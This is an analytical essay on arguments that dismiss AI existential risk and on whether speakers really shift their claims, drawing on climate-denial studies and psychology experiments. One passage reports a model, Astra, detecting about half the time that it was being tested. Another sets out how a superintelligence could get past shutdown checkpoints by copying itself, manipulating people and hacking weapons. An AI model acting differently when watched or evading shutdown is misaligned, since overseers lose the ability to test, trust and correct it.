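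For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about existential risk. AI executives are prominent, but executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. AI companies were also dealing with present problems. Google's chief executive, for example, called biased images from its Gemini system "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. Among politicians, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems, then vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

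The second premise is almost as weak, because attention to one danger of a technology can draw attention to its others. Swoboda and colleagues do accept that there are some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data might not reduce the risk of extinction.

There is little direct evidence on displacement, but most of it goes against the argument. After the surge of interest in extinction in 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI still covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Google searches on AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew, and organisations working on those harms kept receiving grants. The Ford Foundation gave one of them, the Algorithmic Justice League, $1.33 million in August 2023. But the British government's AI Safety Summit that year did concentrate on existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues excuse this by arguing that international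 meetings naturally take up global problems, as climate summits take up warming before local air pollution.

None of this evidence shows what would have happened if nobody had mentioned extinction. Searches for AI ethics, for example, might have grown faster. The evidence also comes from 2023 and 2024, when politicians were much less interested in extreme risks than they are now. In September 2026, according to Noahpinion, Barack Obama was urging Democrats to focus on AI risk, and Bernie Sanders was drafting a bill to ban superintelligence. The claim that politicians concentrate on future AI is therefore more plausible than it was. But somebody would have to count bills, staff and money to find out whether bias and fraud have received less attention as a result.

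Even if talk of extinction takes attention from present harms, it doesn't follow that we should stop talking about extinction. Talk of present harms presumably takes attention from something else too. A speaker also needs the premise that the attention would do more good if it went to present harms. That depends partly on how likely extinction is, a question speakers seemed able to avoid by making the Distraction Argument.

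The *Argument from Human Frailty* starts from the thought that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, malice and gullibility. Swoboda and colleagues set it out like this:

1. Human frailty is a necessary condition of AI posing an existential risk.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. So people can reduce the risk in that way.
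4. There are good reasons to work on those frailties anyway.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are both true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on those scenarios.

They doubt the first premise because researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous in combination, or because AI systems might do part of the research. A defender can answer that failing to foresee such things is also a human frailty, but then every technological disaster comes from frailty, and the premise no longer helps anyone decide what to do. They also doubt that people can overcome their frailties well enough, especially if humanity gets only one chance with superintelligence. They point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so sharply about the danger that at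 least one camp of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

They mainly object to the fifth premise, which introduces the recommendation. They see no reason why people couldn't work on both problems, and finding out which frailties matter most may require studying the doomsday scenarios. The premise could still hold, depending on the numbers. If ordinary work on human failings would cut the risk from 6 per cent to 1 per cent, the 1-unit precaution would no longer be worth taking as well. If that work only cut the risk to 4 per cent, the precaution would still be worth taking. So the argument needs an estimate of the remaining risk, which "frailty is a necessary condition" doesn't provide.

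The *Checkpoints for Intervention Argument* generalises Richards and colleagues' point about automated mines and chip factories. Its first premise is that a threatening superintelligence could arise only by passing several distinct checkpoints. The second lists them: building the machine, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving the machine access to weapons of mass destruction, and losing the ability to switch it off. The third is that people can intervene at any checkpoint they encounter. The conclusion is that people can prevent the catastrophe.

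Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after superintelligence are nearly useless, because such a machine could make money on the markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and keep copies of itself in many places. Their argument relies on Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as far better than people in virtually every field, including persuasion and planning. Anyone who shares Steven Pinker's view of intelligence will say that no such machine is coming, and the later checkpoints might well stop a machine that is far better than people in only some fields.

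They have more hope for the decision whether to build it at all, but that checkpoint works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and cooperate in not building it. The danger can be hard to recognise because new abilities can appear in AI models without warning and developers understand little of how their models work. Cooperation is also difficult. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

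That last piece of evidence now needs an update. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. So a company can stop at a checkpoint, at least briefly and at considerable expense. But Rodriguez also says that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's rules allow it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable requirements.

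The competition that hurries a company past one checkpoint will still be there at the next, so the chances of people acting at each one are unlikely to be independent. If they were independent, and each of five checkpoints had a 70 per cent chance, people would miss all five only 0.24 per cent of the time (0.3 multiplied by itself five times). The real chance of missing them all is probably much higher.

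Even a sound version of the argument shows only that people *can* prevent the catastrophe. To conclude that nobody needs to worry, a speaker has to add that people *will* prevent it. They are more likely to if somebody has paid for the tests, the monitoring and the agreements between companies, so the argument is a better case for precautions than against them. Pinker advised against building a doomsday computer, but not building one is itself a precaution and may be expensive.

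### Uncertainty as a reason to go ahead

Some speakers retreat from "it won't happen" to "nobody knows what will happen" without becoming more worried. Scott Alexander named this the *safe uncertainty fallacy* in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). The fallacy, in his summary, is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, who had just published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023).

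Cowen writes that most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", with American power keeping them fairly safe and no radical technological change. He argues that AI will bring such change, and that the safety may be ending too. Nobody foresaw what the printing press would do, he says, and it helped bring about wars of religion and the writings of Hitler as well as modern science, yet anyone replaying history would still take it. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely, and he calls extinction a "distant possibility" like all the others. He distrusts long arguments about doom because destruction is much easier to describe than the many ways a society might hold together.

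He then asks whether anyone would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answers that we can't stay put, because the old stability is ending whatever happens with AI, and that the choice is whether to get something in return for the upheaval. He argues that AI offers immense benefits and may help with other existential risks, and that waiting might mean China develops it instead. He sees no prospect of international cooperation. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he favours work on alignment and has funded some of it.

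Alexander says he can't find the strong version of this argument, so he tries three versions. The first is that inventions have almost never killed everybody, so the estimate should stay very low without strong evidence. In response, he imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody has a record of past starships to consult, and with AI, people can choose whichever record suits them. About a hundred major inventions have left humanity alive, but by his count there have been about a dozen times when a more intelligent species descended from an earlier one and wiped it out.

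In the second version, extinction gets a 1 per cent chance because it is only one of a hundred possibilities. By that method, listing more harmless reasons for the starship's visit would lower the estimated danger. In the third, a claim without proof gets a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to early assurances that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

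These answers deal well with the arguments they address, but they don't address Cowen's best one. Alexander doesn't quote Cowen's passages about the end of stability, China or alignment research. Cowen expects a great deal of disruption, with the good outweighing the bad, and never says that all will be fine. His case for going ahead compares two uncertain futures, one of which has large benefits, and such a comparison can be valid.

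Cowen's argument has other weaknesses. If nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, he can't be confident that the good will outweigh the bad. Extinction also covers many scenarios rather than one, including engineered viruses and a machine takeover, and fifty separate routes with a 0.2 per cent chance each would add up to about 10 per cent. And even if the old stability is ending, that doesn't make it wise to hurry, because we could still check the technology for dangers before going ahead.

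By 2026 the emphasis was on rivalry. The subheading of Cowen's March article in The Free Press calls it tempting for the government to put the brakes on AI, but adds that "our enemies won't". This is the reply that precaution doesn't work, and it needs evidence about what other countries would do. EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarises another of his objections, that worriers are too willing to give up freedom and strengthen the state to reduce an uncertain risk. That objection is about the downsides of precaution, and like the first, it doesn't depend on radical agnosticism.

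Alexander's own rule is open to question. He says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a 50 per cent probability, and that any other figure needs a specific argument. But "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" exclude one another, so they can't all get 50 per cent. The probability each one gets depends on how one divides up the possibilities, which was his own objection to the list of a hundred, so ignorance alone doesn't support a high probability any more than a low one.

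Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late* (2026) argues that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain, and that one needn't fear extinction to think so. This inference also needs extra premises, since the benefits of AI are unknown and perhaps huge too. The most promising premise is that a delay gives people time to learn, and that they can end it if they regret it but can't undo a catastrophe. Wolajacy would deny that they could end the delay. And if researchers can learn little until the dangerous systems exist to study, waiting would leave them about as uncertain as before.

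## Separating one speaker's shift from differences between speakers

In the invented radio debate, one man made all six statements. Complaints about shifting claims are more often about a group, such as "First they said dangerous AI was impossible, and now they say they can control it." That can be true even if different members of the group made the two claims and nobody changed their mind.

Suppose 100 people publicly dismiss AI risk one year. Eighty say dangerous AI is impossible, and 20 say people could control it. A few years later, 60 of the 80 have stopped talking about AI, and 60 newcomers say people could control it.

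| Speakers | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Said "impossible" both times | 20 | 20 |
| Said "impossible", then fell silent | 60 | – |
| Said "controllable" both times | 20 | 20 |
| Newcomers who said "controllable" | – | 60 |
| Share saying "impossible" | 80% | 20% |

The ratio has reversed even though no one has shifted. Only the 40 people who spoke in both periods could have shifted in public, and they split 20 to 20 each time. A critic who compared the most common claim in each period would see an apparent switch but couldn't name anyone who had switched.

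The totals are also consistent with individual speakers changing their positions. If the same 100 people spoke both times and the split went from 80/20 to 20/80, at least 60 of them must have switched, and all 100 might have. A steady split doesn't show that nobody switched, because 20 people could move in each direction and leave it at 80/20.

The 60 who fell silent never retracted "impossible", so they are still committed to it, and a critic can fairly ask them about it. But neither they nor the newcomers are committed to what the other group says.

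If a critic counts statements instead of speakers, the ratio can change even when the speakers stay the same. A columnist who has always believed both claims might write about the first when a chatbot makes a silly mistake, and about the second when a government proposes mandatory off switches.

### Blaming a group

People accused of a motte-and-bailey sometimes answer that one person made the bold claim and another made the safe one. Shackel accepts this answer to a charge of fallacy, because a fallacy has to occur within a single argument, but he doesn't accept it as an answer to criticism of a doctrine. He says people who declare their adherence to a doctrine can be criticised for it when some of them advance the bold claims "under the cover provided by others who defend the Motte".

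That seems right, within limits. A political party can't escape criticism of its manifesto by having one member defend the popular half and another the sensible half. Anyone who has declared support for the whole manifesto has to defend the bold part or say they reject it. But this criticizes what they stand by and doesn't show that any of them retreated. It also applies only to people who declared their support.

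The other side usually complains that the critic has attacked a *weak man*, a real but unrepresentatively poor version of a view, as if it stood for the whole. (A straw man is a version that nobody holds.) In *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, Scott Alexander credits a friend with noticing that attacking a weak man is the reverse of retreating to the motte, because the critic replaces a position that is easy to defend with one that is easy to attack.

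When people on the same side make different claims, each side can accuse the other of arguing unfairly. Suppose an engineer claims that operators could control a dangerous machine, and a critic responds by refuting a columnist who wrote that no such machine could exist. The engineer complains that the critic chose the weakest claim anyone on her side has made, and the critic complains that she is retreating to the one that is easiest to defend.

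Settling this requires information from outside the exchange: whether the engineer has ever endorsed the columnist's claim, and how common that claim is among the people the critic is talking about. In the first period of the example, 80 out of 100 speakers said "impossible", so the critic would be right to call the claim typical. In the second period, only 20 said it, so he would be wrong to attribute it to the whole group. He could still refute it as the view of those 20, since a false claim that 20 people make in public is worth correcting.

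Alexander advises people to argue about specific propositions. He thinks that if it is even slightly difficult to work out which side is cheating, the discussion went wrong several steps earlier. This is good advice for anyone who wants to know whether operators could switch off a machine that had copied itself to other computers, because the columnist's opinion is irrelevant to that question. The advice is less useful for finding out what the public has been told.

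*Mottes, Baileys, Strawmen, and Cherry Groves* (2021) is a blog post about critical race theory by a writer whose opponent accused him of retreating to the motte when he declined to defend an extreme version of the theory. He answered that the theory's supporters had never held the extreme version. He argues that every academic field contains some people who say idiotic things, so finding a quotation doesn't show that the view is widespread, influential or representative. The number of people who hold a view isn't the only evidence of its influence, though. He contrasts an obscure professor's remark with a position that a major party has made central to its campaigns and that several states have passed into law.

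People who *did* hold the extreme version can give the same reply, so someone has to look up what they said. An accusation he makes himself needs the same check. He contrasts a white paper, which says that antisemitism can't be contained without rejecting "critical social justice", with an opponent's later remark that he has no problem with critical race theory as such. The accusation is fair if the opponent stands behind the paper, but not if he merely belongs to the same side.

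People most clearly share a claim when they put their names to the same text. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and their co-authors all put their names to one essay, so each of them is responsible for both its claim that extinction is extremely unlikely and its claim that humans could intervene at checkpoints. People who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement endorsed its one sentence about priorities, but not one another's forecasts. Similarly, somebody who says "she's right that it's impossible" has adopted that claim but not everything else she believes, and somebody who only speaks at the same conference as her hasn't adopted any of her claims.

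Organisations complicate this because they can hold positions of their own. If a think tank declares in a paper published in its own name that dangerous AI is impossible, and in another two years later that it is controllable, the think tank has changed its position, even if different employees wrote the papers and neither changed their mind. Two columns on its website signed by different employees wouldn't show that the think tank had changed its position.

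In other cases, the critic has grouped together people who never chose to join a group. *AI Risks*, a 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, sorts people into "doomsayers", "reformers" and "warriors", which are useful categories but not groups that anyone joined. The doomsayers include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and a few paragraphs later the discussion of doomsayers includes Elon Musk's reported views on who should have children. One reader objected in the comments that this had nothing to do with AI risk. Another accused the doomsayers of moving their date for an AI takeoff back by 10 to 20 years without admitting that they had been wrong, but named nobody. That may well be true of some people, but checking it would require a name and two dated statements.

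It is legitimate to combine several people's remarks into one argument in order to test it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* does this openly. It attributes its reconstructed arguments to no individual, and states that it does not aim to determine whether a given author endorses all of the reasoning. Such a reconstruction therefore can't be used to accuse anyone of moving from one argument to another.

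### Counting claims about the climate

Researchers have counted how the balance of claims changes in arguments about climate change. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, collected 255,449 documents that 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs published between 1998 and 2020. They sorted the claims into five categories:

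1. Global warming is not happening.
2. Humans are not causing it.
3. Its effects are not bad.
4. Solutions will not work.
5. Climate science and the climate movement are unreliable.

They first tried using 60 undergraduates as coders, who agreed with one another very little. The measure was *kappa*, which compares how often coders agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

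The agreement score is 0 when coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The students averaged 0.19. If two coders would agree half the time by chance, a score of 0.19 means they agreed about 60 per cent of the time.

Coan and colleagues had 30 volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate myths, code paragraphs for contrarian claims. At least three people coded each paragraph without knowing who had written it, and the majority decided its label. In tests, the volunteers recognised each of the five kinds of claim between 86 and 97 per cent of the time, but on the 20 test paragraphs that contained no contrarian claim, they were right only half the time. People who spend their spare time rebutting a view may be quick to see it where it is absent, and the same could happen with coders who worry about AI.

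The researchers then trained a classifier on the volunteers' labels. It achieved an F1 score of 0.79 out of 1, a measure that combines precision (the share of its labels that are correct) with recall (the share of the claims in each category that it finds). It missed 36 per cent of the claims that solutions won't work, but only 20 per cent of the claims that warming isn't happening, so it probably understates the share of arguments about solutions.

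At first, the think tanks attacked solutions about as often as they attacked science and scientists. After 2008, they mainly attacked solutions. The blogs attacked science and scientists most throughout, though their arguments about policy increased over the last decade. Outright denials, which make up the first three categories, held steady or declined as a share of the total in recent years. The blog figures before 2007 come from only a few blogs, so early changes could easily reflect which blogs existed at the time.

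Part of the change depended on what was being debated at the time. In the second quarter of 2009, when the US House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to cap carbon emissions, over 40 per cent of the think tanks' claims were that climate policies are harmful. The think tanks may have believed this for years and said it more once there was a bill to oppose. A later study, summarized on Skeptical Science, found something similar on Twitter. In five million climate tweets from 2022, bursts of contrarian claims coincided with political events, natural events or posts by influential people on either side.

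*The New Climate Denial* (2024), a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, applied Coan and colleagues' classifier to YouTube videos. The Center is a campaigning organisation and wanted Google to stop paying for climate denial videos. It split the transcripts of 12,058 videos into one-minute snippets, in which the classifier found 34,692 claims. The videos were posted between January 2018 and September 2023 on 96 channels known to have promoted climate denial. Old Denial, the Center's name for the first two of the classifier's five categories, fell from 65 to 30 per cent of the claims, and New Denial, its name for the other three, rose from 35 to 70 per cent.

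Nearly all of the fall came from the claim that warming isn't happening, which dropped by 34.3 percentage points, while the claim that humans aren't responsible dropped by 0.8. "New" is also a slightly odd name, since Coan and colleagues found many attacks on climate science in the early 2000s.

Two researchers checked the classifier's labels on 600 snippets, and both agreed with the label for 78 per cent of them. They could see the label while judging, which makes agreement easier. They chose 30 snippets for each kind of claim, plus 90 with none, to test rare claims properly. The 78 per cent therefore doesn't measure accuracy across all the transcripts, most of which contain no denial.

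A type of claim can become more frequent even as its share of all claims falls. The Center says that both videos and claims increased over the period. If there were 100 claims at the start and 300 at the end, Old Denial would have grown from 65 claims to 90 while its share fell from 65% to 30%. John Cook, one of Coan's co-authors, wrote on Skeptical Science (2021) that people were still repeating the climate myths of the early 1990s.

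### From claims to people

The Center for Countering Digital Hate says that climate deniers changed their tactics, and offers two case studies. One is the psychologist Jordan Peterson, whom its summary lists among the influential deniers who followed the trend. But the Center also says that he rarely posted climate denial on his channel until 2021, when his output of New Denial rose sharply. If so, he is much more like one of the 60 newcomers in the invented example than someone who changed his story.

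The other is BlazeTV, a media company whose channel moved from Old to New Denial. A channel can make that move by booking different guests. Its founder, Glenn Beck, is a better candidate for a speaker who shifted. In 2010 he said that there had been "zero warming for over a decade", and more recently he denied that climate change had caused any wildfires. But these claims are compatible, and the report quotes no challenge or retraction between them, so they don't show that he retreated from the first.

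Both studies also began with sources already known for contrarian claims. A blogger who decided that he had been wrong and closed his blog would disappear from the later figures, so honest corrections are especially easy to miss. Dismissals that combine several claims cause a different problem. Coan and colleagues left paragraphs with several claims out of the classifier's training, and the Center's researchers accepted a label if it matched any one claim in the snippet. Someone who says "it isn't warming, and even if it is, we aren't the cause" has made two claims, but the statement may get only one label. If he repeats it in another video and it gets the other label, he will seem to have changed his position.

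Errors in coding matter much more for individuals than for totals. Suppose a coder has to decide whether each AI statement says "impossible" or "controllable", and gets 90 per cent right. In the first period of the example, he would put the share of "impossible" at 74 per cent:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

In the second period he would put it at 26 per cent, so the reversal would still be obvious. But a speaker who says the same thing both times will seem to have shifted whenever the coder gets exactly one of the two statements wrong. If his mistakes are independent, the chance of that is

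2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Of the 40 people who spoke twice, about seven would appear to have shifted although none had. At 78 per cent accuracy, the number would be about 14. The Center says its results are a guide to broad trends, not to exact instances of a claim. Anyone accusing a particular person of shifting should check that person's words in a record like the one described earlier.

### Counting arguments about AI

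A search of the preprint server arXiv found no similar counts of dismissals of AI risk from 2025 and 2026, though one may exist elsewhere. Several studies count something related. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) classifies the harms from AI that news outlets report, and *Unmitigated?* (2026) classifies the risks that large companies acknowledge. Neither counts arguments that a risk deserves no attention, and a company that stops mentioning a risk hasn't necessarily dismissed it.

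In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts to study how people interpret AI, including whether they want to speed up its development or slow it down. They remark that large-scale research on how people talk about AI is still fairly scarce. They also conducted 30 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 27 in 2023. A difference between the two rounds would show that individuals had changed their views only if the same people took part in both.

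The closest equivalent to the climate counts is Koçak and colleagues' study of the Lex Fridman podcast, which covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Of its 209 conclusions on existential risk, 87 are optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Across all its topics, later episodes are slightly more likely to contain pessimistic conclusions. This could be because guests have become more pessimistic or because Fridman has invited more pessimistic guests.

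Optimism also covers much more than dismissal. One guest, the roboticist Sergey Levine, said current risks come from unreliable systems and human misuse rather than from systems that are too capable. Koçak and colleagues code this as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability, although the claim is only about present systems. The most common optimistic argument about existential risk in their data, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, came from ten different speakers. Another, that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, appears in six chains of reasoning. A critic who finds the first argument in an early episode and the second in a later one still has to check whether the same guest made both.

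The climate categories can't simply be applied to AI. Measurements contradict the claim that the world isn't warming, but none yet contradict the claim that superintelligence is fifty years away. A coder could record the second claim without calling it denial.

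## Explaining a shift without presuming dishonesty

Someone who first says "never" and later says "not for decades" may have been asked a different question, used a vague word, or learned something in between, so the shift alone doesn't show that they were insincere. Each of these explanations would show up differently in a record of their statements. A critic can still say that the speaker retreated, even if the explanation is innocent, such as forgetting the earlier claim.

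### Different questions and vague words

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. It found that 42 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These figures total 119 per cent, so at least 19 per cent agreed with both statements if everyone answered both questions. The two opinions are compatible, because AI might cause a catastrophe without being generally intelligent. But if an expert who held both gave a journalist the first opinion in May and the second in June, readers would think she had changed her mind.

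If an expert's answer changed because she was asked a different question, the questions in the record will differ, and she will give her old answer again when somebody repeats the old question.

Vague words can produce the same effect. Field defines AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and notes that answers in earlier surveys depended on the definition. A speaker might use "AGI" both for a machine like that, which she expects within five years, and for one that can do every human job, including plumbing, which she expects in fifty. If she later says she meant the second kind, that explanation is stronger when she had used that meaning in writing before anyone objected than when it first appears the day after the criticism. But people often notice an ambiguity only when a critic points it out.

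Whole arguments can be vague too. Scott Alexander has written about one that he calls the "coffeepocalypse": people once worried about coffee, and coffee turned out to be fine, so AI will be fine. He had often heard the same argument about overpopulation and global cooling. Taken literally, it is hopeless, because one false alarm says almost nothing about the next. He asks how anyone could be stupid enough to believe it, but he also tries several charitable readings:

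- *Most technologies turn out well.* But overpopulation and global cooling aren't technologies.
- *Prophecies of doom have a terrible record.* But nobody thought coffee would kill everyone, and some predictions of mass death have come true.
- *Worried people can be wrong.* This refutes only those who are certain of disaster, and few people are.
- *Remember all the other moral panics.* Then the speaker needs to show that panics are more common than warnings people wrongly ignored, such as those about tobacco and leaded petrol.
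- *Coffee is one piece of evidence among many.* It might count for a little if the speaker had picked it at random, but for almost nothing if he went looking for false alarms.

Alexander also noticed that he had accepted a similar argument from his own side. Stuart Russell likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had thought this was a good warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible, but it too relies on a single case.

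He ends up still baffled by the coffee argument. The moral panic interpretation probably deserves more credit than he gives it, since a listener who remembers only the warnings that came true would learn something from a list of false alarms, even without a full count of both kinds of warning. He was also trying to understand many different people, who may not all have meant the same thing.

Suppose a speaker starts with the example of coffee and, when challenged, says she only meant that most panics come to nothing. That may well be a clarification, but then she should be willing to discuss tobacco, because her claim depends on the proportion of false alarms. If she responds to the point about tobacco by saying that nobody can be certain of disaster, she has moved to another reading of her claim.

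### New evidence and unfamiliar arguments

People who changed their minds because of evidence can usually say what it was, and it should have appeared before the change. Their related opinions should change as well. Someone who decided after the Hugging Face break-in that AI agents can do serious damage should also have become less confident that companies can contain them. In his second article on his P(doom), for example, Liam Robins named the developments that had changed his mind and revised several estimates, some downwards. New evidence is unlikely to explain a change halfway through an interview, unless the interviewer supplied it.

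An argument that others have known for decades can also be new to a speaker. Yampolskiy thinks this is common. His list of reasons why people are sceptical of AI risk includes not knowing the literature and knowing only its weaker arguments.

Field's survey tested that idea. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 10 per cent responded. They rated how well they knew several terms from AI safety, including *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of it, which is a slip.)

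Those who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The gap was wider on whether people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Of those who knew about *scalable oversight*, meaning ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

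Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But about 9 per cent of his sample were AI safety researchers, who know the terms used in that research because of their work and may have chosen that work because they were worried. So familiarity could be a result of worry as easily as a cause of it.

He also ran an experiment, which is a better test of whether meeting an argument changes people's minds. The survey software randomly gave each person one of four short texts:

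- an account by Stuart Russell of why AI might not do what people want
- an older warning by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk

Participants rated the same statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This doesn't rule out a real effect, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people, about 22 per text, reached the final part of the survey.

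Unfamiliarity with an objection is therefore a weak explanation for dismissals in general, but it can still be right for a particular speaker. Someone new to the objection will probably answer clumsily at first, and perhaps concede too much, then settle on a more careful position and keep it. If he had answered the same objection in print two years earlier, it can't have been new to him.

### Reasons that never mattered much

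In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a blog post called *Is That Your True Rejection?* about people whose stated reason for refusing something isn't what decided them. For example, an investor may turn down a young company, saying its sales aren't growing fast enough. The founders could spend a year increasing sales and find that the investor still isn't interested.

The same thing can happen with dismissals of AI risk. A columnist might say that dangerous AI is decades away when her real objection is to governments licensing software. If a critic refutes the forecast, she will readily drop it, give another reason, and stay just as confident in her conclusion. Her real reason may appear elsewhere, perhaps in an old column about encryption. She isn't necessarily hiding it, since people don't always know what persuaded them, and "decades away" may have seemed like the kind of reason an interviewer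 wanted.

Sometimes several claims come from one general view of AI. In Field's survey, people who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that operators could always turn them off and that the risks were overstated. Someone who thinks of AI as ordinary software could honestly make any of these claims, depending on the objection. Refuting one claim wouldn't change that general view, so switching to another isn't necessarily evasive.

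People may change their idea of what an issue is about when the facts go against them. Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015) tested this in *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability*, with four experiments on religion and American politics. In one, they gave 174 supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage supposed scientific findings that either supported or contradicted their position. Campbell and Friesen report in Scientific American's *Why People "Fly from Facts"* that people on both sides were more likely to call the issue a matter of moral opinion when the findings contradicted their position, and more likely to say their opinion was based on facts when the findings supported it.

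In another experiment, 117 religious people read either a neutral article or one that criticised religion. According to Friesen, the critical article claimed that the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, had removed society's need for God. After reading it, the highly religious participants gave more weight to reasons that evidence can't test, such as the idea that people need God to live morally, but the less religious ones didn't.

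The other two experiments tested whether people hold untestable beliefs more strongly. In one, some of 179 Americans were reminded that they could look up much of President Obama's record, such as job creation. The reminder made his supporters' and opponents' ratings of him about 40 per cent less polarised. In the other, which had 103 participants, highly religious people reported stronger beliefs after reading that God's existence would always be untestable than after reading that science might one day investigate it.

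A commentator on AI might start with "machines can't do that" and, when one does, say that the real issue is whether people want to live in fear. If he changed his argument because of the facts, the moral claim won't appear in his earlier statements, and he may return to factual claims as soon as the news supports them again. If he cared about living without fear all along, he should have made the moral claim even when the news supported his factual ones.

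These studies are a reason to take this possibility seriously, but they don't show how common it is among commentators. They compared groups who had read different things and didn't track individuals moving from one kind of reason to the other. A search found no independent replication. Also, a moral claim isn't flawed just because evidence can't refute it. In its summary of the research, the British Psychological Society (BPS) gives "genocide is wrong" as an example of an untestable belief that is valuable to people.

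### Forgetting one's own position

A speaker who says "I have always said that" may believe it. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to test whether people notice when their opinions are reversed. They asked 160 people walking through a park in Sweden to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. Half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated topical issues, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight terrorism.

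The experimenters then asked each person to turn back to the first page, read out three of the answers and explain them. By then, a paper slip with the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing a new set in which two of the three were reversed. People who had agreed that governments should not monitor e-mail now saw their own high rating beside a statement that governments should monitor it.

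Participants corrected slightly fewer than half of the reversals, usually assuming that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged from the transcripts that 53 per cent of the participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their own view at least once. Participants missed reversals even on issues they cared about. Nearly a third went unnoticed when the original rating had been a 1 or a 9, and people who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing.

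Other researchers have found the same effect, called *choice blindness*, in other settings. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then had to explain their choice while holding the picture they had rejected. They missed 87 per cent of these swaps at the time. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that the effect has been replicated in a variety of domains, though many questions about it remain open.

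The experiment in the park was still very different from an argument on television. Participants saw what looked like a record of their own answers, had little reason to distrust it, and had probably never defended those answers in public. Among politically active people, those who rated topical issues noticed more reversals at the time than those who rated general principles. A commentator who has argued about AI for ten years is probably more like the people in that first group than like the average passer-by. Some participants may also have noticed a reversal and said nothing, although Hall and colleagues asked about it several times afterwards and thought that people's surprise was genuine.

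The experiment shows that a fluent, confident argument for a new position is poor evidence that the speaker remembers holding a different one. It doesn't show that commentators forget what they think.

A speaker who has forgotten his earlier claim will typically deny any change until somebody plays the old clip, then look surprised and either admit the change or try to make sense of it. An insincere speaker could make the same denial, so a speaker's response to the clip is more informative than what he said before seeing it. Forgetting can't explain why he would flatly deny saying words he has just heard himself say.

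### How little a shift proves

All these explanations mean that sincere people will shift fairly often. Imagine 100 people who dismiss AI risk, of whom 10 are insincere, meaning that they don't believe what they say about it. Suppose that 90 per cent of the insincere speakers shift under criticism, and 60 per cent of the sincere ones. Then 9 insincere people and 54 sincere ones shift, and the chance that someone who has shifted is insincere is

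9 / (9 + 54) ≈ 0.14.

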